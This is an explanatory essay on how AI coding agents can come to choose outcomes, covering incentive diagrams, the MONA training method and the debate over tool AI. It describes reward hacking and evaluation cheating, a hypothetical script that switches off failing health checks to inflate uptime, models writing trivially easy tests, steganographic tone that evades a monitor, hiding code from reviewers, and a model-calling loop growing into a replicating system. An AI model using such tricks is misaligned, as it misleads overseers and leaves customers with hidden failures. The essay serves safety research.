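Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that take a person eight hours. It completes 40 properly, cheats on 25 and fails 35. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 65 percent if it counts as success, and 53 percent if the evaluators exclude the attempts that involved cheating. The time horizon is below eight hours if cheating counts as failure and above eight hours otherwise. METR's result shows that cheating was common enough to change a headline measure of ability, but a time horizon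 is no evidence of what a model would do outside the evaluation.

### More code and few extra releases

Companies often measure their programmers' use of AI by the amount of code it produces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

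At the upper figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or a little over twice as much for each release. Some of the extra work may have improved the programs in ways that release counts don't measure. Some may have been waiting for people to review it, which would fit the longer merge times in the Harvard study of software firms. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because a program can become more useful to the people who already have it.

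The amount of code an agent writes is a poor measure of what the code achieves. A company that rewarded a coding agent for each change it submitted would encourage the agent to split its work into many small changes, and the number of changes could rise without the company gaining any new users.

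## When writing code amounts to choosing an outcome

An AI that writes code is choosing outcomes only if the code's effects influence both the AI's score and its choice of code. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have developed a formal test for each condition.

### The path from program to score

The test for the first condition uses a diagram in which an arrow means "can change":

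```
Scored on results:     program text → execution → outcome → score

Scored by reviewers:   program text → score
                       program text → execution → outcome
```

When trainers run a program and score the results, its text affects what the computer executes, the execution affects the outcome, and the outcome affects the score. If reviewers instead score the program only by reading it, it may still run later and have the same effects, but those effects don't influence the score.

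*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls such drawings causal influence diagrams. Each contains a decision (here, which program to write), a utility (here, the score) and any other variables that matter. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can change its score by influencing that variable. The paper proves that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of forward arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. Such a chain runs through the outcome in the diagram for results but not in the diagram for reviewers.

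Their definition compares two expected scores:

E[*U*(*X_d*)] ≠ E[*U*]

*U* is the score under the best possible choice, and *X* is the variable in question. *X_d* is the value *X* would have had under some other decision, *d*. *U*(*X_d*) is the score if *X* took that value and everything else stayed the same. The incentive exists if *U*(*X_d*) differs from *U* for every optimal way of choosing.

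### Two scripts and two scores

Suppose a company asks an AI for a script that restarts its web servers when they fail. A monitoring program sends the website 100,000 test requests a month, called health checks, and reports the percentage that succeed as the site's uptime. The AI could write Script A, which only restarts the servers, or Script B, which also installs a scheduled job that switches off any failing health check and switches it on again once the site has recovered.

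With script A, 99,000 checks succeed and 1,000 fail, for an uptime of 99.0 percent. With script B, the site is down just as often, but its extra job prevents about 900 of the failing checks from running. The monitor counts 99,000 successes out of 99,099 checks, or 99.9 percent. Reviewers find the extra job odd and rate script B lower.

| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' score | **0.95** | 0.80 |
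| Measured uptime | 99.0% | **99.9%** |
| Actual uptime | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Trainers who reward the reviewers' score will select script A. Those who reward measured uptime will select script B, even though the site is down for customers about seven hours a month with either script.

The definition gives the same result. If uptime is the score, script B is the best choice, with a score of 99.9. Changing only the measured uptime to its value under script A lowers the score to 99.0, so there is an incentive to control measured uptime. If the reviewers' opinion is the score, script A is the best choice, and changing the uptime leaves its score at 0.95.

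Many real scores combine reviewers' opinions with measured outcomes. Suppose the trainers put uptime on a scale where 99 percent counts as 0 and 100 percent as 1, so that script A gets 0 and script B gets 0.9. If the reviewers' opinion has weight *w* and uptime has the rest, script A scores 0.95*w* and script B scores 0.80*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*). Script B scores higher whenever *w* is below about 0.86, so giving uptime 15 percent of the weight is enough to select it. If the trainers instead enter uptime as a plain fraction, 0.990 against 0.999, script B scores higher only when uptime has more than about 94 percent of the weight. The choice of scale can therefore decide which script the training favours.

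### What an incentive does and does not imply

A path in the diagram shows that a design could create an incentive. If every script the AI could write led to the same uptime, the path would still be there, but the AI would gain nothing by influencing uptime. The diagram also contains no quantities, so it can't show which of two incentives is stronger. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the analysis depends on how well the analyst knows what affects what.

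The definition also describes the best possible choices, and a trained model may fall well short of them, for example because it never tried a script like B. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates incentives from intentions for a related reason. An intention concerns why a system chose as it did, whereas an incentive concerns whether a system making the best choices would gain or lose from controlling a variable. A system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An analyst could therefore rule out an intention by showing that no such path exists, but only if the model is choosing solely for the score, and it may have picked up other aims elsewhere in its training.

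A program can cause harm that the AI writing it has no incentive to cause. Suppose reviewers give higher scores to scripts that keep detailed logs, and the logs gradually fill the disk until the website stops working. A full disk doesn't change the AI's score, so the AI has no incentive to fill it, but it will keep writing scripts that do. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive.

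### Would the author write something else?

The second condition concerns the author of the code. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it is not an agent because its shape would not change if the pipe were wider.

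Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the researchers put the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time instead, choosing right would succeed only 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that had learned about the change would choose left. The mouse's choice depends on where the cheese usually is, which is evidence that the cheese is the reason for the choice.

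The same experiment works for script B. Suppose the company changes its monitor so that a switched-off check counts as a failure. Script B now scores slightly below script A, because the job takes a few minutes to switch the checks back on. An author who included the job to raise measured uptime would leave it out after learning of the change, but one who had copied it from an old maintenance script would probably keep it. A model's scripts vary, so an experimenter would have to compare many of them, for instance 1,000 for each version of the monitor.

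A further experiment can show whether uptime is a means or an end. The company leaves the monitor as it was but stops using uptime in the score. If the author no longer responds to changes in the monitor, uptime mattered only because it raised the score. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of intervention to identify which variables an agent pursues for their own sake. For example, if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring about the ice.

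The result also depends on what counts as the author. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because retraining with the new monitor would produce a different model. They generally don't count the finished model as one, because its parameters no longer change.

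Language models complicate this, because a user can describe the new monitor in a prompt. If the model then leaves out the job without retraining, it has adapted by itself. A model that adapts only after retraining depends on the training process to connect the code with its effects.

### Foresight and scoring

The two scripts illustrate the four combinations of foresight and scoring:

| | Score ignores measured uptime | Score depends on measured uptime |
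|---|---|---|
| **Model does not predict effects** | Writes script A, because reviewers like such scripts | Comes to write script B, if it ever happens to produce one |
| **Model predicts effects** | Can foresee what script B would do, but gains nothing by writing it | Can write script B in order to raise measured uptime |

Selection can favour script B without any foresight. Suppose the model writes 1,000 scripts, and 10 happen to include the job that switches off failing health checks. The trainers keep the 100 scripts with the highest measured uptime and train the model to write more like them. All 10 scripts with the job are among the 100, so they make up 10 percent of the examples. If the model's next 1,000 scripts have the same proportion, 100 include the job, and those 100 fill the next selection. After two rounds, the model has learned to include the job without needing to represent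 what a health check is.

This process can only strengthen what the model already produces. If one script in a billion included the job, the trainers would probably never see such a script. But a model that can predict effects could work out the trick without first coming across it by accident.

Being able to predict the outcome doesn't by itself give the model a reason to choose script B. If reviewers set the score, a model that correctly predicts an uptime of 99.9 percent still scores higher with script A (0.95) than with script B (0.80). It could use the same prediction to warn the company about the job. But the model could have a reason to choose script B if a user told it to get uptime above 99.5 percent by any means, or if it had learned in other training to raise whatever figure a company measures.

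When a model both predicts a script's effects and gains from them, writing the script amounts to choosing an outcome. If the model lacks foresight, that choice is made in training and the model carries it out. The company gets script B either way, but the two models would behave differently after the company repaired the monitor. The model without foresight would go on writing the useless job until somebody retrained it. The model with foresight could look for a new way to reach 99.9 percent, perhaps by making the website more reliable or by interfering with the monitor in a way the company had not anticipated.

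### Scoring the work and not its results

The simplest way to cut the path is *process-based scoring*, in which reviewers judge each piece of work and nobody feeds the results back into the score. In the example, this selects script A. The drawback is that reviewers can't reward work they don't understand. If a script C used an unfamiliar but sound method that would raise actual uptime to 99.95 percent, reviewers might give it 0.70 and lose the improvement.

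When a task has several steps, separate scores for each step don't cut the path by themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the scores of the steps that follow, so an early step can earn points by making later ones easier. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this credit. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods maximise different quantities at step *t*:

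- Ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)
- MONA: *r*(*t*) + *A*(*t*)

Here *r* is the score for a step, *T* is the last step, and *A* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer therefore has to supply all of the method's long-range planning. The researchers use the path criterion to prove that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later scores. It still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, for instance by making a step look more useful than it is.

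In one of their programming experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed. This score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten models with each method.

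One of the problems was to determine whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Suppose the model writes ten correct tests in which the answer is always "true". A program that answers "true" to everything passes them all, so the model earns 0.1 for the tests and 1 for the program, a total of 1.1. If the model writes varied tests instead, and its program passes eight of them, it earns 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total and so favours the easy tests. Under MONA, that step earns 0.1 in either case, so the easy tests have no advantage.

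The trained models behaved as expected from this arithmetic. Those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that were correct but too simple, scored well on them, and did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests and higher on the thorough ones. Both groups had received the same step-by-step scores, so the difference came from how the training used them. The paper presents the results as curves without stating final scores, so the size of the gap is hard to quote.

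The setting was also somewhat artificial. The base model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve its performance, but they believe it also affected what the model tried.

MONA doesn't prevent a trick that fits into one step. In the second step, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Script B is also a one-step trick, because the harmful job is part of a single script. If *r*(*t*) included measured uptime, MONA would select script B as readily as any other method would. MONA would protect the company only if the job were the first half of a longer plan, such as one that weakens the monitor in one step so that a careless change in the next goes unnoticed.

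How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's estimate of future value were perfect, MONA would find the best possible behaviour. If the estimate reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But it would probably not discover anything like the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a mistake. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because reward hacking was still detectable and the stakes were fairly low.

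A second experiment shows the trade-off. An agent in a small grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and could earn a second point by first blocking the camera that was supposed to end the game. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's estimates contained added errors, an agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all.

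### How results get back into the score

Cutting the path is hard because good reviewers think about consequences. A reviewer who reads script B and predicts higher measured uptime may approve it for that reason. The score then depends on a predicted outcome. Everitt and colleagues analysed a similar design, in which a system that recommends posts earns points for the clicks that a separate model predicts. This system has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks but not to change users' opinions. An AI scored by reviewers with foresight likewise chooses code for its effects, but only those the reviewers expect and approve of. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight to make the AI useful over several steps.

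Better forecasters can make an overseer more likely to reward a trick. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on the AI's eventual score. Traders who spotted a trick would bet on a high score but might not mention the trick, so the overseer would reward it unknowingly.

Reviewers also learn from experience. Suppose they give script B 0.80 in January and later see that sites running it reported 99.9 percent. In March they give a similar script 0.96. The diagram has no arrow from the March script's own results to its score, but the results of earlier scripts have changed how the reviewers score. Kenton and colleagues raised this objection to the predicted-clicks design. If its model learns from past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will eventually change the predictions, and the recommender will adapt to it. By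 their test, the system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no path. They conclude that analysts can trust such diagrams only when the scoring rule doesn't depend on how the outcomes come about.

Farquhar and colleagues produced the problem in an experiment on loan decisions. A model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the decisions no longer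 depended on nationality.

The researchers then stopped having the overseer judge the rewritten text directly. They gave the text to a fixed model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The hidden signal came back because a doubtful tone led the fixed model to the rewarded answer. This is good evidence that approval based on results can undo the method's benefit, although it comes from one artificial task.

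A company could keep the score independent of results by forbidding its reviewers to learn how approved scripts turn out, but the reviewers would then never discover mistakes in their standards and so wouldn't improve.

### Removing only the dangerous path

Some methods score actions by their results but leave out the effects that an AI could exploit. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a correct reward for. The method scores an action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action.

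In the example, the delicate part is the monitor and the default action is to leave it alone. The trainers calculate the uptime script B would have had with every check switched on. This is 99.0 percent, the same as script A's, so the extra job earns nothing. A script that made the servers more reliable would still get full credit.

The paper illustrates the lost reward with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route. The long route earns 1 point, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short route earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long route. The 9-point loss is intended, because the designers didn't want the agent to earn those points by pushing someone. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short route, because it adapts to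 changes it has no incentive to cause.

Trainers have to identify the delicate parts, then estimate what would have happened to them under the default action. The estimate is easy for a health check that would have failed. For effects that unfold over several steps, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that trainers can't get the estimate from experiments alone and need a simulator or further assumptions.

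Side effects also remain. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift continued because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, a script would lose no points for using so much memory that it crashed the monitor.

A more drastic method, suited to forecasts, is to calculate the score as if nobody had used the AI's output. Suppose an AI predicts next week's uptime, and in one randomly chosen week out of 20 the company hides the prediction until the week is over, then compares it with the result. If only those weeks count, the AI can't improve its score by influencing what people do, because nobody reads those predictions in time to act on them. The drawback is that the company gets only two or three scores a year and has no forecast to use in those weeks.

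The same method fails for scripts, because all scripts have the same effect if nobody runs them. Trainers could instead apply the method to the scoring rule. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe an earlier proposal by Armstrong and co-authors in which the rule depends on what would have happened if the AI had taken no action. Reviewers' standards would then come from people whose views the AI's code had not affected, though such people become harder to find as AI writes more code.

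### Searching for the highest grade

These methods all change what the grader considers. Some alignment researchers object to any design in which an AI searches for whatever a grader will rate highest, however good the grader is. Every grader makes mistakes, and a search for the highest grade also finds the largest mistakes in the AI's favour.

Suppose every script the AI considers deserves a rating of 0.80, and the reviewers' errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-rated of 10 scripts will score about 0.88 on average, and the best-rated of 1,000 will score about 0.96, even though the code is no better. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*.

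An AI that understands its reviewers can look for scripts that exploit a particular weakness instead of relying on random errors. If the reviewers tend to skim long files, for example, it can hide the health-check job on page 40. Making the reviewers more capable helps only if they stay ahead of the AI's ability to mislead them. Checking a script is usually easier than writing one, but it may not be when the author designed the script to deceive its reviewers.

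The objection is weaker when the search is narrow. A programmer who rates three ordinary scripts and picks the highest-rated will sometimes choose wrongly, but she is unlikely to find one that completely misleads her. The danger grows with the number and variety of scripts the AI considers. MONA reduces it by preventing the AI from preparing such a deception over many steps, but within each step the AI still gains from a higher rating.

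The objection applies to an AI that aims for high grades. It does not rule out training on grades, because a model trained that way may come to aim at something else, such as making the website reliable. An AI with that aim would have no reason to choose script B, since switching off a health check doesn't make the site more reliable. But it would still choose code for the code's effects on the world, and changing how reviewers grade scripts would not alter that.

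## The dispute over AI that only writes plans or code

An AI that cannot run code can still choose what code to write based on the effects it would have. It could write a script, explain what the script would do, and let a person decide whether to run it. AI researchers have argued since at least 2012 about how much safety this arrangement provides. Most of that debate took place before coding agents were in common use.

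### Karnofsky's tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. An agent takes actions to maximise some quantity. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the user to follow or ignore.

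Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could work in the same way, and he sketched one in pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, the response by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky, reproduces the sketch. In simplified form it is:

```
goal = interpret(request)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action)
    score = goal(outcome)
    keep the action if its score is the best so far
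report(best action)
```

This program is a planner, since it predicts the outcome of each action and compares the outcomes. But it only produces a report, which the user can examine part by part. If someone asked it how to free 200 gigabytes on a file server, it might report that deleting everything over 90 days old in one folder would free enough space, and list the files. Replacing `report` with `carry_out` in the last line would make it an agent.

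Yudkowsky replied that the `report` step is much harder than it looks. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Nobody can read that, so a useful program needs a standard for selecting what to tell the user, and each obvious standard has a flaw. A program that selects reports for their good results may tell the user something false if believing it would lead to a good result. A program that selects reports for how happy they make people may talk them into taking drugs.

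Requiring accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from the commenter Viliam_Bur, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die whatever he does, having predicted that he will respond by killing himself. His suicide would make the answer true and end the disease at no cost.

The failure Yudkowsky describes occurs only if the program chooses its report for the report's effect on the reader. Karnofsky's loop scores actions and then describes the one with the highest score, so it doesn't choose its report this way. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for plans too complicated to describe in full, because the program must then run a second search, over possible descriptions.

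He also disputed Karnofsky's forecast that developers would naturally build tools, which Karnofsky based on the claim that most software makes suggestions to people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without their users' approval, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that communicates with them, but for most of the rest, asking a person would take too long or add too little. AWS's deployment pipelines are a later example of such software.

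Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to work out exactly what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion and had not made much progress, though he did not claim that human approval is worthless.

### Solving problems and achieving outcomes

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo took up the question again in September 2021, in a long online exchange that Nate Soares moderated. Ngo suggested that some of the work that worried Yudkowsky was relatively safe because it consisted of "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky answered, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." He argued that the label on a task makes no difference if a powerful system's output can set off a dangerous chain of events.

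Ngo then refined his distinction, suggesting that a system trained mainly to predict might understand the world better than people do but lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. He thought an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. He cited GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as partial evidence because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

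Yudkowsky conceded that developers could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent, especially if its output was a proof that another program could check. Science worried him more because people have to understand and judge the results, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, which means searching for a setup that will have particular consequences. He accepted that having an AI analyse data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be meaningfully less dangerous.

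Code can fall anywhere on this scale. A routine that sorts a list is close to a theorem, and a program can check the result. A script that restarts failed servers is closer to an experiment, because its author has to predict how particular machines will respond. Yudkowsky ranked writing code for new AI systems near the dangerous end, as more dangerous than designing microscopic machines.

Yudkowsky also doubted that training could keep the skills apart. As a comparison, he described a system that drives red cars very well. Even if it has never been trained on blue cars and never drives one, it will have nearly all the ability it needs to do so. Developers could in principle build a driver that only works with red cars, but he claimed that ordinary training methods would find the more general driver first.

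Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead us in the other direction. As long as nobody knows how separate human abilities work, people will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume any thinking being must both see and hear.

### Plans that a system only writes down

Three days later Ngo asked about a system that makes excellent plans and "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked what standard the system would use to select plans. If it selected plans that people would approve, it would be searching for a way to get approval. If it avoided that, its plans would still lead to a chosen result when people followed them. He saw no obvious safety gain in having a person retype a DNA sequence into an email to a laboratory instead of letting the AI send it.

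Ngo then proposed a planner for hypothetical situations. Given a goal and a description of a situation that doesn't exist, it would return a plan that would achieve the goal there. Yudkowsky accepted that this design was coherent and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He worried that it could be changed too easily, since anyone could feed in a description of the actual world. Soares noted that even then the planner would only describe plans, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system.

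Ngo later summarized the hypothetical planner as doing consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. It works out what would achieve a goal, but it doesn't choose what to write in order to achieve one.

Yudkowsky wanted to focus on the work of finding a plan rather than the kind of system doing it. As an example of a program that safely outputs a plan for saving the world, he gave a one-line `echo` command that prints an instruction for Ngo to go and save it. This plan is safe but useless because writing it took no thought. A plan that would really help would be hard to find, so a system that found one would have to understand a great deal about how to change the world.

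Two months later, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued with Yudkowsky about the same design. Shah accepted that plans with a large impact require consequentialist reasoning. But he pointed out that a plan carried out by people can lead to disaster only if it is too complicated for them to foresee the result. Having people execute the plans would therefore raise the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous, perhaps by enough to make a difference. Yudkowsky replied that the gain would be insignificant for plans powerful enough to matter. He wrote that no person could check the purpose of every instruction in a plan to build microscopic machines atom by atom.

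Much of this disagreement comes from Yudkowsky's belief that someone would have to use an advanced AI to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. He was therefore interested only in plans powerful enough to do that, but few uses of code involve such plans. Shah's point is much stronger for a plan to encrypt a database, which a competent engineer can check in a few minutes.

### Having effects and being chosen for them

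Every output has effects, as Yudkowsky remarked, but this doesn't separate dangerous systems from safe ones. A printed bus timetable affects when people leave home. It matters more whether a system selects its outputs for their effects. A system can do this by selecting the plan that would work best if someone followed it, or by selecting whatever text will have the best results once someone reads it.

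Suppose a company's website has 99.0 percent uptime, and a planner has found two scripts that would improve it. The radical script would raise uptime to 99.9 percent, but the company's engineers have only a 50 percent chance of agreeing to run it. The modest script would raise uptime to 99.5 percent, and they have a 95 percent chance of running it.

| | Uptime if run | Chance of being run | Expected uptime |
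|---|---|---|---|
| Radical script | **99.9%** | 50% | 99.45% |
| Modest script | 99.5% | 95% | **99.475%** |
| Radical script with a more persuasive description | **99.9%** | 60% | **99.54%** |

Ngo's hypothetical planner compares the figures in the first column, so it outputs the radical script and gains nothing by describing it persuasively. A planner that compares the figures in the last column prefers the modest script to the plainly described radical one. But it does better still by making the radical script sound more attractive, so unlike Ngo's planner, it has a reason to influence the engineers.

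So Ngo was right that a system can reason about consequences without trying to bring them about. But if the engineers run the radical script, they get its full effects whichever planner wrote it. The hypothetical planner doesn't try to persuade anyone, but it can still include a step that harms customers because that step raises uptime.

### Randomly chosen plans that succeed

Two later arguments put the danger in the plans themselves. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger asks readers to imagine every plan that anyone could write down in some formal language. MIRI is the current name of the Singularity Institute. Someone picks a plan at random, with a weighting for length, and the only thing known about it is that carrying it out would achieve an extremely ambitious technical goal. His example is a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger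 argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone:

1. The goal is so hard that any plan which achieves it probably involves gaining knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats, almost whatever its goal is.
3. People could interfere with the plan, and they depend on air, water, food and sunlight that it could use for something else.

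None of these steps mentions an agent. Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself". He says this is true of the vast majority of successful plans for such goals.

The argument applies when a harmful step helps achieve the goal. If the goal is a measured uptime of 99.9 percent, for example, switching off failing health checks may take less code than making the servers more reliable. For an easy goal such as sorting a list, a command to delete the user's files would make the program longer without making it sort any better, so there is no reason to expect such a command in most programs that sort correctly.

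Even for hard goals, Bensinger needs a further premise, that AI developers are on course to build systems whose plans resemble random successful plans more than the plans of very clever people. MIRI argues for this premise on the grounds that training searches for whatever works, and that a system can imitate people well without being like them inside. The evidence from coding is mixed, and it comes from tasks far easier than simulating a brain. Models copy human habits closely enough to leave blanks for the user to fill in, as Zhang and colleagues found with AWS configurations. But models scored on tests during training also find tricks that no trainer wanted.

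*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reaches a similar conclusion through a partly fictional dialogue between Raemon, who wrote it, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They imagine asking an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Most possible plans don't work. Most of those that do involve acquiring power, and most ways of acquiring power are bad for people. Wentworth says the hard part is finding one good plan, whereas people imagine an oracle producing 100 plans, of which perhaps half are reasonable.

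How much a human check helps depends on what proportion of the AI's plans are good. Suppose reviewers pass every good plan and catch 99.9 percent of the bad ones. If half the plans are good, about one approved plan in a thousand is bad. If only one plan in a million is good, the same reviewers will approve about 1,000 bad plans for each good one.

Training changes the proportion, but the dialogue doesn't settle whether it raises or lowers it. Raemon suggests that training an oracle to give reasonable-seeming plans might make the dangers in those plans harder to see.

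### Chess in place of cancer

Ngo replied to the dialogue by applying the same argument to tasks other than curing cancer. These included beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search through moves and evaluate the results without trying to take over anything. Ngo thought it very probably failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy. But then something must distinguish curing cancer from chess, and the dialogue contains no explanation of what that is.

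A commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a large company is hard and involves the world at every step. Someone replied that this still gives no reason to draw the line at one level of difficulty instead of half or twice that level.

Another commenter tried to defend the argument even for chess. An oracle asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might advise the user to ask him about his recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that the user knew about his affair, and would lose on purpose. An actual chess program would never produce this plan, because it searches only through chess moves and has no representation of Madrid. The example therefore shows that the subject of a task matters less than what the search covers, since a search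 through everything a person could do to win at chess extends beyond the board.

Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would do most tasks better, but he was asking about the *first* AI able to do each task well. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete with one another, and hardly at all to do science, so an AI trained for science might surpass people at it while being comparatively poor at seizing power. If so, selecting systems for success at science need not produce dangerous agents, at least at first. He accepted that this reasoning would stop being useful once systems became general enough to do everything easily.

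Neither side showed where safe tasks end and dangerous ones begin. But Ngo showed that the argument about successful plans can't be valid for all tasks, so its defenders need to say what a particular task requires before calling that task dangerous.

### A script that calls the model in a loop

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, gives an example that is directly about code. It is a story about a very capable language model whose developer has carefully avoided building an agent. The model has no wants and no memory between uses, and it can't sustain more than the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time.

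The developer asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model answers that he should buy them online. He asks for a better way, and it replies with a short script for him to run, which works roughly like this:

```
ideas = ask_model("List ways to get paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    code = ask_model("Write code that does this: " + idea)
    run(code)
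```

The model's training data included text about language models, and a program that uses one to try many ideas is a plausible answer to the question. The model has no plan to escape or gain power. In the story's main version, the developer looks at the script, understands it and doesn't run it.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* then considers what would follow if he did. The script might crash, send thousands of emails, or place a dozen orders for paperclips. In the worst case, one call to the model writes code that coordinates the other calls. Later calls add error handling, a database of results and copies on other machines, until a large system of programs is pursuing paperclips. The model never changes, and each call produces only a short piece of text.

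In this scenario the agency belongs to the running program. The model writes text, the script repeats the calls, and the operating system makes the changes with the developer's permissions. Someone who examined the model alone for goals or long-term plans would find none, and would learn little about what the model, script and operating system could do together. The same is true of more ordinary programs, such as a scheduled job that calls the model every night.

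The script is a weaker agent than Veedrac suggests. It has an actuator but no sensor, because it never checks whether any paperclips have arrived. A variable name is also misspelled in the version printed in the story, so each request for code would omit the idea it was supposed to implement. Kyoto University's backup script similarly ran with a variable that had no value. The rest of the process therefore depends on later calls to detect and fix what the first script lacks.

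In the comments, Ngo objected that the post "reads more like a story than an argument", though he admitted that he had not read it very carefully. He also thought it misleading to picture a system that makes a complete plan and needs agency only to carry it out, since in practice carrying out a plan requires further thinking. He argued that an oracle and an agent might differ by one line if intelligence were unlimited, but that this idea confuses people about realistic systems. Veedrac answered that the model in the story does work step by step, and that the ability to produce good next steps is separate from the arrangement that carries them out.

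Ngo's first criticism is fair. The story describes one way a system without goals could become part of something dangerous, but it gives no reason to think each step is likely, and the final steps are far less certain than the first. The early part of the story has held up better. A commenter, Kronopath, pointed to a project that let people operate a computer's command line in plain English through GPT-3. Veedrac replied that GPT-3's code posed no such risk, and that the story used code only because it is quick and precise. Still, the project showed that people would readily choose to connect a language model to a command line, without the model having to suggest it.

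### Positions in between

Some researchers accept that hard plans require agent-like thinking and hope to confine that thinking to internal steps. To design a complicated machine, an AI might have to decide which article to reread, which possibility to explore, and when to learn more chemistry. It would choose these actions for their consequences, but the consequences would stay inside its own work. Acquiring more computers for the same purpose would be an external step. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a powerful system would take only internal steps. Programming also blurs the boundary. Running a test looks internal, but tests at AWS can reach other teams' live systems.

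In an unfinished dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss a system that pursues a goal only by certain methods. Their example is an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project, which requires it to set objectives, plan, test its ideas and revise them. mattmacdermott suggests that it could do all this with the computers allotted to it, know how to break into a server for more, and see no reason to. On this view, knowledge and goal-directedness can vary separately. A single system could choose its chess moves by looking ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it had heard.

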